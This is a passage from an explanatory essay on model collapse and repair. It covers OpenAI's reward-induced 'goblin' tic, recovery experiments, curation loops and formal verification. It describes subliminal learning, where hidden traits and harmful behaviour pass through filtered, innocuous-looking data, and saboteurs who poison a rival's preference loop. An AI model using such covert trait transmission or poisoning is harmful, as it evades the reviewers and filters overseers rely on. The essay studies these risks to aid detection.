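3. The model uses that word more often in its rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Training on the examples makes the model still more likely to use the word.

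After the fourth step, the habit can continue without the original reward, because the model imitates any goblins in its examples, whatever the reason those examples were chosen. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

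In an unfiltered loop, a rare word usually disappears because later samples don't include it. Here the reward made a rare word more common, a change that a developer checking only for lost words would have missed. The reused answers could then pass that increase on to the next model.

OpenAI hasn't shown how much each part of the loop contributed. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, as contaminated fine-tuning data would cause it to do. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected it directly. Separating the effects of the data and the reward would require training otherwise identical models, one with the reward but clean examples and another with the goblin examples but no reward.

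### Repairs at different stages

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. Retiring the personality removed the prompt that most often brought out the habit but didn't change what the model had learned. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data containing the creature words.

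The filter required some judgement. A program can find every mention of pigeons in a dataset, but an answer about city birds should include them. Deleting every mention would remove legitimate knowledge along with the tic. When OpenAI checked frogs, it found that the same kind of word could be a symptom in one case and ordinary usage in another.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. The instruction forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Willison, 28 April 2026). Gizmodo noticed that it appeared twice. *Wired* reported the ban on a Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day (Mother Jones, 2026).

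An instruction like this works around the habit without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI illustrated this by publishing a command that launches Codex without the goblin ban, for users who wanted the creatures back.

The published figures don't show whether the deeper repairs worked, because they end with GPT-5.5, which had started training before those repairs. Altman's public remarks were jokes. He said that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins", and ProPakistani's *ChatGPT's Next Model Could Be Called 'Goblin'* (2026) quotes him suggesting "Goblin" as the next model's name.

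### Noticing a fault and acting on it

People noticed both faults before any automated test raised an alarm, but the first observation didn't lead to a full repair in either case. Testers had doubts about HH before its release, but the company trusted its numbers more. OpenAI measured the increase in goblins in November and decided it was minor. The link to the Nerdy personality emerged only after GPT-5.4, about four months after the first check.

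A program could easily count "goblin" once somebody had named the word. Comparing the frequency of every word between two releases could have found it without anyone suspecting it, and might have led to an earlier first warning. The repair wouldn't necessarily have come earlier, because OpenAI already had the 175% figure in November and didn't consider it urgent.

Long training runs add to the delay. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies commit a data centre to training for months and have little influence over it once it starts. They therefore may not discover an unwanted habit until months after it entered the process. Riedl also blames pressure to release new models with limited capacity for testing.

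OpenAI has since tried to find unexpected faults sooner by having AI models read real conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes models that look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it. They group similar faults to reveal wider patterns. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same, otherwise harmless, offer of further help.

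The judges also picked out known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to look for. More capable models did better at the task. On a test set that included problems found by human testers, GPT-5 detected faults more accurately than OpenAI's older o3 and o1 models, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts.

People still supply much of this system's information through their reactions, the written standard and the experts' labels, but nobody has to read millions of conversations or name the fault in advance. The method could probably have caught some of the complaints about GPT-5.1's overfamiliar tone. It seems less suited to catching sycophancy, because it starts by looking for unhappy users. Flattery often improves a user's mood, at least at first, so the search would miss those conversations.

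## Restoring a model that has already degraded

OpenAI could withdraw the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous version. Without such a copy, repair is harder, and Xie and Hu write that collapse is "generally considered irreversible". Part of this claim is supported by a theorem that a closed training loop can't undo its own losses. The stronger claim, that even outside data can't repair a collapsed model, has much less support, although few researchers have tried such a repair.

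### What a closed loop cannot recover

The theorem is the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let D₀ be the original data and θₜ the model in generation t. In a closed loop, each model learns only from its predecessor, so its only connection to the original data runs through that predecessor. Therefore

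I(D₀; θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(D₀; θₜ)

Information about the original data can't increase from one generation to the next. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes collapse as a gradual loss of this information.

Suppose the original data record which of two equally likely countries a village is in, which is one bit of information. If each generation has a 5% chance of switching the country, the first copy retains 0.71 bits. After ten generations, the answer is right 67% of the time, and only 0.09 bits remain. Better prompts or longer training on the loop's own text can't recover the other 0.91 bits, but a single lookup in an atlas restores the full bit. The model might switch back to the right country by chance, but no one could tell from the loop's own text that it had.

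The inequality covers information about the original data, so a model can still improve at tasks where it can calculate whether an answer is right, such as the Countdown puzzle. The inequality also applies only while the loop stays closed. A saved checkpoint or an archived copy of the data gives a later model information about the original data that didn't pass through the loop. A closed loop therefore can't reverse collapse, but a developer who kept the original data can still train a new model on it.

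### Recovery with 10% human-made data

Suppose a loop has reduced the variance of a bell curve from 1 to 0.1. From now on, human-made data make up 10% of each round's training data, and the model writes the rest. Ignoring sampling noise and any drift in the mean,

new variance = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × old variance

The variance rises from 0.1 to 0.19 after one round and 0.27 after two. The missing variance starts at 0.9 and shrinks by 10% each round, so it halves in about seven rounds. Without human-made data, the variance stays at 0.1, and in practice sampling noise would usually reduce it further.

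| Human-made share | Rounds to halve the missing variance | Rounds to bring the variance back to 0.9 | Human-made data used, in full batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 219 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If each round needs new human-made data, gradual repair uses about twice as much of it as one round of training on human-made data alone. A developer with an archive can reuse the same data but still has to pay for the extra rounds.

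The developer could restore the curve by widening it if somebody remembered that the original variance was 1, but that number is itself outside information. No single number would be enough for a language model that has lost thousands of facts. Raising its temperature makes the output more varied but doesn't bring the facts back.

More general theory also predicts recovery. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that when a bell curve is estimated repeatedly, any fixed share of human-made data above zero leads to the true distribution, though smaller shares take longer. A shrinking share can also work if it shrinks slowly enough. Halving it each round (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) is too fast, and in the example would leave the variance stuck at about 0.27. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* reaches the opposite result, that a declining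 share always fails, probably because its assumptions differ, for example about how much data each round uses. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves convergence for a much wider range of models. The speed of convergence is limited by the learning method or the share of human-made data, whichever is more restrictive.

Rare words are harder to restore than variance because sampling keeps removing them. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) ran loops of simple models that predict each word from the two before it, starting with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations without fresh human text, 20% of the rare words were left in the training text. The figure levelled off at 49% with 10% fresh text in every round, and at 75% with 30%.

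These levels reflect a balance between the words that fresh text adds and those that sampling loses. The balance doesn't depend on where the loop starts, so a loop that had already fallen to 20% should climb back to about 49% with 10% fresh text, and no further. To recover all the rare words, the developer would have to put the original text back into the training data and keep it there.

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* reports a less encouraging result from an early experiment with a neural language model. Adding new human-written stories in each of six rounds, roughly one for every four synthetic ones, only slightly slowed the loss of variety. The bell-curve example is therefore more useful for explaining why recovery is possible than for predicting how long it takes.

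### Attempts to restore a collapsed model

Few experiments have tried to repair a collapsed model, and those use small models or short runs. Bohacek and Farid (2023) ran one of the most direct tests in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*. They retrained Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on 900 faces, then used the retrained model to make faces for the next round. By the fifth round the faces were badly distorted, even when only 3.3% of the training images were synthetic. Retraining on real faces alone did no damage. The distortion also spread to unrelated prompts, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

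Bohacek and Farid then retrained a model that had trained on 25% synthetic faces, using only real faces for five more rounds. Its FID, which compares generated images with real ones, returned to the original level. Some faces recovered, but others kept the artefacts. A second score, for how well each image matches its caption, averaged 27.3 after the repair, compared with 35.1 for the original model. They say that this score "almost recovers", which overstates the result, because the gap is nearly three of the original model's standard deviations. They measured recovery on faces, so the test doesn't show whether the sunflower pictures recovered too.

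Zhang trained a small language model on children's stories in a loop and tried to restore it from four stages of that loop. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) after one round of repair.

| Generation when repair began | 0.5% real data, 400 steps | 2% real data, 800 steps | 10% real data, 1,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 51 | 41 |
| 4 | 57 | 45 | 37 |
| 6 | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| 8 | 124 | 61 | 39 |

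Zhang concludes that a model becomes harder to restore as collapse progresses. Results from the weakest repair support this for the later generations, but generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 at every level of effort. With the strongest repair, the stage of collapse hardly mattered. Even those repaired models remained far worse than models from loops that had limited synthetic data from the start, which ended with a perplexity of about 12. More rounds might have closed the gap. Zhang ran the repair on only one loop. The stronger repairs also used both more real data and more training, so the results don't show which of the two helped.

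The Olmo 3 family of open models is a larger example, though it lost variety in post-training rather than over repeated generations. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that fine-tuning on reasoning examples from two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. The developers then fine-tuned the resulting 7-billion-parameter model on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, which recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety.

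Much of that wider material was synthetic text from several GPT models, so this partial recovery didn't require new human writing. But the recovery didn't last. Two further stages of training, on preferences and then by reinforcement learning, left the finished model with 34% of the base model's variety.

### Comparing the repairs

The choice of repair depends on what the developer saved and on how much the model has learned since the fault began.

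| Repair | Main cost | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to a checkpoint | Whatever the model has learned since | Decide which version was healthy |
| Retraining from preserved data | Up to a full training run | Keep an archive and choose what belongs in it |
| Further training on fresh human-made data | New data and more training | Write or license text, or set up instruments |
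| Removing a faulty reward or data source | An investigation, and usually more training | Decide whether a pattern is a fault |
| An instruction that masks the fault | Very little | Notice the fault and describe it |

Rolling back to a healthy checkpoint, if one exists, is the quickest complete repair. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes, so storage is a minor expense. The bigger drawback is losing the progress made since the checkpoint, which is why OpenAI didn't go back further than the previous version of GPT-4o.

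Le compared two versions of OPT-125m, the small language model from the early collapse experiments, in training loops. One version returned to the original pre-trained weights before each round, and the other carried its latest weights forward. Both trained on research paper summaries, 30% of which were human-written. Compared with a model trained only on human-written summaries, the version that restarted typically gave rare words 38% less probability and then levelled off. The other version gave them 56% less and was still getting worse.

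Restarting did much worse when the knowledge was new. Le invented 2,000 people and trained the models on which city each one lived in, again with 30% human-style data stating the current truth. If nobody moved, the version that carried its weights forward named the correct city for 65% of people in later rounds, compared with 19% for the version that restarted. If each person had a 40% chance of moving between rounds, the figures fell to 28% and 12%, and the carried-forward version named an outdated city for 21% of people. The original weights preserve old knowledge well but contain nothing about these people, so every restart discards what training in the loop added about them.

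Xie and Hu propose that the developer first lower the synthetic share of the training data, then make the generated text more varied, then add human-made data, and finally return to the last stable checkpoint. They don't report testing this plan. The first two steps can limit further damage, but only the human-made data and the checkpoint can restore what the model has lost. If the model has already lost a lot, trying the milder steps first could waste several rounds of training.

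Retraining from preserved data replaces the damaged model entirely, but it takes more compute than any other repair if it starts from scratch. The Olmo 3 base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, while the fine-tuning that partly restored its variety used only 2.2 million examples. If the damage occurred after pre-training, a developer can avoid most of this compute by restarting from the clean pre-training checkpoint.

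Further training on fresh human-made data preserves what the model has recently learned, but the model affects the supply of that data. Le points out that people who can ask a model have less reason to find things out themselves, and they then write down what it told them. In Le's mathematical model, finding something out takes effort worth a share c of the value of a right answer, and asking takes none. People switch to asking until the model's accuracy falls to 1 − c. When c is 0.3, accuracy settles at 70%, and nobody is better off than before the model existed. If users can check an answer with effort worth 0.05 and look it up when it is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le confirmed this by simulation but didn't test it on real users.

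Removing a faulty reward or data source stops new damage but doesn't change what the model has already learned, so it works best with a rollback or more training. A word filter like the one OpenAI used against goblins may miss part of the problem. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write material unrelated to owls, and trained a second model on that material. The second model also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers filtered the material. This happened only when both models came from the same starting model, which is the usual situation in a training loop.

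The weakest repair is to change how a model responds without changing its parameters, as OpenAI did with its instruction not to mention goblins. The Olmo study tested a comparable measure by making the reasoning models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Their answers varied in meaning about as little as before on nearly every task, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tests of maths, code and following instructions.

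### Finding clean data

Most of these repairs need data that the loop hasn't affected. The simplest source is an archive from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Text generators existed earlier, but they produced far less of the text on the web. Most web pages don't carry a date, but a page captured in a 2021 crawl must have existed by then, even if it has since changed.

Archives become outdated. If 5% of facts change each year, about 19% of the facts in a four-year-old archive are wrong. An archive can restore vocabulary, style and older knowledge, but a repaired model still needs newer sources for recent events.

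Provenance records are the best way to identify a developer's own synthetic data. Xie and Hu recommend recording which generation produced each item, which sampling settings it used and which filters it passed. A program can write these records automatically. If the developer later finds a fault in one source, it can remove all the items from that source without guessing their origin from the text. Such records can't identify pages that other people's models wrote. Bohacek and Farid suggest licensing material from trusted sources, but warn that provenance isn't always available or reliable.

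A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output. In a common design for text, a secret key marks half the vocabulary at each step, and the generator slightly favours the marked words. Ordinary text uses marked words about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses them 60% of the time, 200 words will include about 120 marked ones, a count that ordinary text would reach by chance about 0.3% of the time. The chance of ordinary text reaching 600 in 1,000 words is less than one in a billion.

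These figures assume the text is unedited. Paraphrasing weakens the pattern, and Bohacek and Farid note that a skilled adversary can remove a watermark from an image. Watermarks also identify only the output of systems that use them, and anyone running an open model can leave them out. A missing watermark is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

Detectors look for signs of AI authorship without the cooperation of the generator's developer. The share of AI text they miss matters most for repair. That share has no single value for the open web because it varies with the generator, the length of the text and how much people have edited the text.

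Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, about the false-alarm rate in Pew's study. If 10% of the pages are AI-written, filtering reduces their share to 1.1%. If 35% are AI-written, as the studies of newly published pages suggest, the share after filtering is 5.2%. That is more than the 3.3% that ruined the faces in Bohacek and Farid's experiment, though repeatedly fine-tuning one model on 900 pictures is an unusually harsh test. False alarms can also do damage if they fall mainly on an unusual style of writing, because the filter then removes part of the tail that the repair was meant to restore.

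With all of these methods, people have to choose an acceptable error rate and check samples instead of every page, particularly samples of the kinds of text that a detector handles badly.

### Correcting outputs with a simulator

A program can also improve synthetic data before a model trains on them. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (Gillman, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) did this for a diffusion model that generates human movements from written descriptions. The model's errors included feet that slid along the ground or sank into it. The researchers passed each generated movement to a simulated body, which imitated it as closely as the laws of physics allowed. The next model trained on these corrected movements together with the original recordings.

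Their theory describes an ideal corrector by the formula

corrected distribution = (p + γp*) / (1 + γ)

where p is the current model's distribution, p* is the best distribution that this kind of model can represent, and γ is the strength of the correction. At γ = 1, the result is an equal mixture of the two. At γ = 1/9, p* makes up 10% of the mixture, so if p* has the original variance, the narrow bell curve would recover at the same rate as with 10% human-made data. An ideal corrector could therefore restore a collapsed model, but building one requires knowing the distribution that the model has lost.

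The simulator is only a partial substitute. Gillman and colleagues ran the loop for 50 generations, in one case with 64 real movements and an equal number of synthetic ones. The model's quality and variety deteriorated without correction, but with correction it eventually did about as well as a model trained only on the real movements. Because the real recordings stayed in the training data throughout, the experiment shows that correction can prevent collapse, but not that it can reverse it.

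Correction has an advantage over filtering because it can turn a bad output into something the model would never have produced. The corrector determines how much variety this adds. In a test on handwritten digits, researchers replaced each generated digit with the nearest of 16 average shapes for that numeral. The corrected images could therefore include at most 160 different pictures, and any further variety had to come from the real digits in the training set.

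People wrote the physics software and supplied the recordings, but no one corrects individual movements in this method. People also have to know what the simulator can't check. The researchers left out movements involving chairs because the simulated body couldn't interact with objects. The simulator also can't check whether a physically plausible movement matches its written description.

### Steering away from the self-trained version

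Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, use the damage from self-training as a guide to improving a model. They start with a model whose parameters are θᵣ, train it briefly on its own images to get a slightly worse version, θₛ, and then move the original parameters in the opposite direction:

new parameters = θᵣ − w(θₛ − θᵣ)

The number w sets how far to move. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models With Synthetic Data* describes an earlier method that also steers away from what a model learns from its own output, but does so while the model generates each image.

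Neon improved several kinds of image generator. On a standard set of small photographs, it reduced one diffusion model's FID from 1.78 to 1.38, using 6,000 synthetic images and 1.75% more compute than the original training. A larger model's FID fell from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% more compute. In another test, a model trained on 30,000 photographs and then treated with Neon performed nearly as well as one trained on all 50,000.

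This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the original model may contain information that its outputs don't fully reflect, for instance because the usual way of generating images favours typical ones. Neon can shift probability back toward rarer images that the model still represents, but it can't recover those it has lost completely. The experiments also started with working models trained on real images, so they didn't test whether Neon can restore a model after many generations of collapse.

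*When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) identifies a gap in the proof that Neon should work. The proof assumes that if a generator favours typical outputs, moving away from self-training must bring the model closer to the true distribution. In the paper's counterexample, the true distribution is a bell curve with a variance of 1. If the model's variance is 0.8 and brief self-training narrows it to 0.76, moving the other way with w = 5 gives the true value of 1.0. But if the model starts too wide, at 1.2, and self-training narrows it to 1.15, the same reversal gives 1.45 and makes the model worse. Self-training narrows the curve in both cases, so its direction alone doesn't show whether the true variance is larger or smaller than the model's.

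Reversal at least moves a model that has become too narrow in the right direction. Goyal and Yadav show that this is typical when a bell curve in many dimensions is fitted to relatively few examples, because the fitted curve is far too narrow in some directions. This may help explain Neon's success, though image generators are much more complicated than bell curves.

They also point out that better images don't prove that the model itself has improved. If the generating procedure makes images too uniform, a model that has become too varied can compensate. The images then improve while the model's own distribution moves further from the true one. A developer who later changes the procedure could lose the improvement.

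The choice of w also brings in outside information. Alemohammad and colleagues chose it by FID, which compares a model's output with real images. So although Neon needs no new real images for training, it does need a set of them for deciding when to stop. A program can search for the best value of w, but people have to supply that set and decide whether it covers the rare cases that matter.

### Editing damaged parameters

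In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a language model had repaired a damaged copy of itself without any training. They made a copy of a 27-billion-parameter model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve maths problems. The undamaged model started with only the information that some values were corrupt, but it could examine the copy's parameters, run it on practice problems and see which answers were right.

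A model found the faulty matrix in a damaged copy of itself and replaced the damaged values with its own. The repaired copy solved 33% of a set of new maths problems and regained 83% of the original model's accuracy on image tasks that were not used in the repair. Models from the same family with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters all failed to make the same repair.

No engineer located the fault, so machines can do more of the diagnosis than OpenAI's 2025 repairs might suggest. People mainly contributed a set of practice problems with reference answers. But noise in one small block is much easier to repair than collapse, in which knowledge is missing and the damage may spread across all the parameters. The model that made the repair was also an intact copy of the damaged model, so a developer in the same position could restore full accuracy by loading that copy.

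## Where human judgement fails and where machines can replace it

People contributed to most of the repairs described so far by noticing a fault, keeping an archive or writing reference answers. But their choices can also narrow a model. They cannot see some faults, and others are too numerous to check. Programs already do part of this work without a person judging each item.

### Mild preferences that take over

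Image generators often produce several versions of a picture and let the user pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains pictures that Midjourney users picked this way, so a model that trains on it learns from their choices.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this as a training loop. In each round, users see K outputs from the current model and pick output x with probability

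e^(r(x)) / Σⱼ e^(r(xⱼ))

where the reward r measures how much they like an output. The next model trains only on the picks. If K is very large, its distribution is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^(r(x)) / Eₜ[e^r]

where Eₜ[e^r] is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. This is the reweighting formula for a verifier, with users' liking in place of the acceptance probability.

Suppose a model gives two equally good answers equally often, and users who see one of each pick the first 55% of the time. With large K, every round multiplies the odds of the first answer by 55/45, or about 1.22. The table shows how often the model gives the first answer. In the last column, half of each training set is human-made text in which both answers are equally common.

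| Round | Users choose between 2 outputs | Users choose among very many | Very many, half human-made data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 73% | 55% |
| 10 | 73% | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | 89% | 98% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore keeps rising until users like all the remaining outputs equally. In theory, the outputs that share the highest reward keep their original variety, so the loop doesn't have to end with a single output. In practice, finite sampling would gradually reduce that variety too.

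They also show that, for large K, t rounds of picking have the same effect as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty of 1/t for moving away from the original model. A developer who only collects users' favourites can therefore end up with the same model as one who trains directly on a reward, and the penalty weakens with every round.

Human-made data limit the drift if they make up part of every round. The average reward still ends up higher than in the original data, but the model stays within a fixed distance of the original distribution. This guarantee holds only if the synthetic share of the training data is below 1/K, where K is the number of options users choose among. For users who choose among four pictures, the synthetic share must be less than a quarter.

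The experiments suggest that this limit is stricter than necessary. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and kept 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images, using a classifier's scores in place of human preferences. When the score was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the loop produced almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in any label, the balance between the ten kinds of image still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. The balance held when two thirds of the images in each round were real photographs.

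No person chose any of these images, so the experiments illustrate the mathematics better than they describe real taste. Real choices also depend on who makes them. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of another set of rated images that its raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

### Minorities and saboteurs

Users may also choose outputs in bad faith. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform, so that the rival's next model drifts away from what its users want. The company learns those users' preferences from its own customers, then works out which choices would do the most damage if reversed.

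If a share φ of the users are malicious and have their own reward s, the formula for large K becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · [(1 − φ) · e^(r(x)) / Eₜ[e^r] + φ · e^(s(x)) / Eₜ[e^s]]

Wei and Zhang prove that the loop still moves toward what honest users like if e^r and e^s are positively correlated, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the correlation is negative.

In the example with two answers, suppose the malicious users always pick the second. If they make up 5% of users, the first answer's share settles at about 73% instead of the answer taking over. With 10% malicious users, its share settles at 45%, and with 20% the answer disappears, even though the other 80% of users mildly prefer it. A small group can easily overturn a large group's weak preference because the loop responds to how consistently people choose as well as to how many of them there are.

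Wei and Zhang conclude that adding human-made data isn't a sufficient defence. In the example, when 20% of users are malicious, making half of each training set human-made keeps the first answer from disappearing, but its share settles at 45%, which is below its original share and doesn't restore what users wanted.

The same formula also describes an honest minority with strong tastes, so the numbers alone don't distinguish sabotage from disagreement. The 10% who always pick the second answer may speak a dialect in which it is the normal one, in which case their choices keep that dialect in the model. A platform that removes "malicious" users because they disagree with everyone else could speed up the loss of variety.

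### Human labels written by a model

A person's judgement adds outside information only if that person actually made it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for synthetic text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

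A follow-up later that year by an overlapping team estimated that around 30% of workers on Prolific, a similar marketplace, used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. The model-assisted summaries were of high quality but resembled each other, so a developer who checked only quality would have had no reason to reject them. These estimates are three years old and cover one kind of task, so they don't show how often annotators use models today.

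Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are wrong, and people filtering them accept all the correct ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. About 12% of the accepted data are then wrong. If 30% of the judgements secretly come from the model, and it approves everything it wrote, the filter accepts 44% of the wrong outputs and the error rate in the accepted data rises to 23%, though the developer would still describe all of these data as human-reviewed.

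### Traits that readers cannot see

Careful, honest reviewers can also miss a fault because no individual example reveals it, as happens in subliminal learning. In the owl experiment described earlier (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model wrote number sequences and a student model trained on a filtered set of them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that such students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the same model did before this training. Harmful behaviour spread through numbers in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

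Gisler and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with ordinary sentences whose meaning is fixed. They instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded any paraphrase that didn't closely match the original meaning. Students trained on the rest were more likely to choose their teacher's favorite animal than students of a neutral teacher, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 points for eagles. The effect was only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and was not statistically significant for owls.

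A teacher model that loved dolphins passed on this preference even when it faithfully paraphrased sentences that criticised them, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". Its students still became 18 points more likely to choose dolphins. Gisler and colleagues inspected samples by hand and found that fewer than 0.5% had softened or reversed the criticism. But they didn't have independent people rate the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning remain possible.

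Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed that subliminal learning occurs but found it uneven. In one Qwen model, training on number sequences raised mentions of Donald Trump from 0.06% to 78% of answers about politicians. A model from the Ministral family showed almost no effect, and some animals became less popular after training that should have promoted them. In the same study, a simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's sequences from an unbiased one's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a person reading the sequences one at a time would have little chance of telling them apart.

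### How robust the effect is

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's parameters. In the paper's tests, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the whole model was trained. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt.

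Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA when they trained all the parameters of a small model. Both results can be correct, since the two teams used different models and training methods. Tang and colleagues also tested the earlier finding that teacher and student must come from the same starting model. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every comparison student did, and the typical increase in those cases.

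| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every comparison | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually weak.

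Part of the hidden signal may be simple enough for a program to find. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. These random sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. A difference in frequency too small to see in one sequence can add up across 10,000 sequences. A developer with data from an unbiased copy of the teacher could compare the number frequencies in the two datasets, which no reader could do by eye.

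Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each item and testing that model for unwanted traits. This shifts the work from reading data to examining the model that produced it, but the test still has to include the right trait. Xie and Hu point out that an inherited trait may be harmless and that the studies cover only one round of training. It is not yet known whether such traits fade or grow over many generations.

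### More output than people can review

Reviewers miss even visible faults when there is too much to read. Programmers normally submit changes to shared software as pull requests, which colleagues inspect before accepting. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reports that AI tools now write pull requests faster than people can review them, and that other AI tools increasingly do the reviewing. Code accepted this way can become training data for the next model. If the reviewing model is similar to the one that wrote the code, the process begins to resemble self-review.

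The clearest figures come from a related task, checking the faults AI finds in existing software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview searched 281 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible security flaws. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them, about 8%, and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and adopted 97 fixes. Anthropic attributes the drop-off to a shortage of people to check the work.

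If the unreviewed reports were as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 19,000 more would be genuine. This is a rough guess, because there is no evidence that the reviewers took a random sample. Still, it suggests that review mainly held up correct findings, which does a different kind of harm from letting bad ones through.

A small team can measure the quality of a large batch of programs by checking a random sample. If they check 300 programs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch are faulty. But a batch of a million could still contain up to about 10,000 faulty programs, and the sample doesn't identify which ones. To remove them, the developer needs a check that runs on every program.

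### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification is the strongest check of this kind. A person or program states a property in a formal language, such as "this code never reads past the end of its memory", and supplies a proof. A proof checker then tests every step. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that AI should prove its own code correct instead of leaving people to review it. A model that writes nonsense does little harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program, so experts can examine it once and rely on it for any number of proofs.

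Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project in which the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs and check for crashes. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure.

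The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour, full time, would need about 90 years to finish them, but the proof checker makes this unnecessary. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of these bugs, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, let certain inputs write past the end of the program's memory.

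These are existing libraries, not a model's training examples, but a developer could use the same check as an outside verifier for generated code.

### What the proofs leave out

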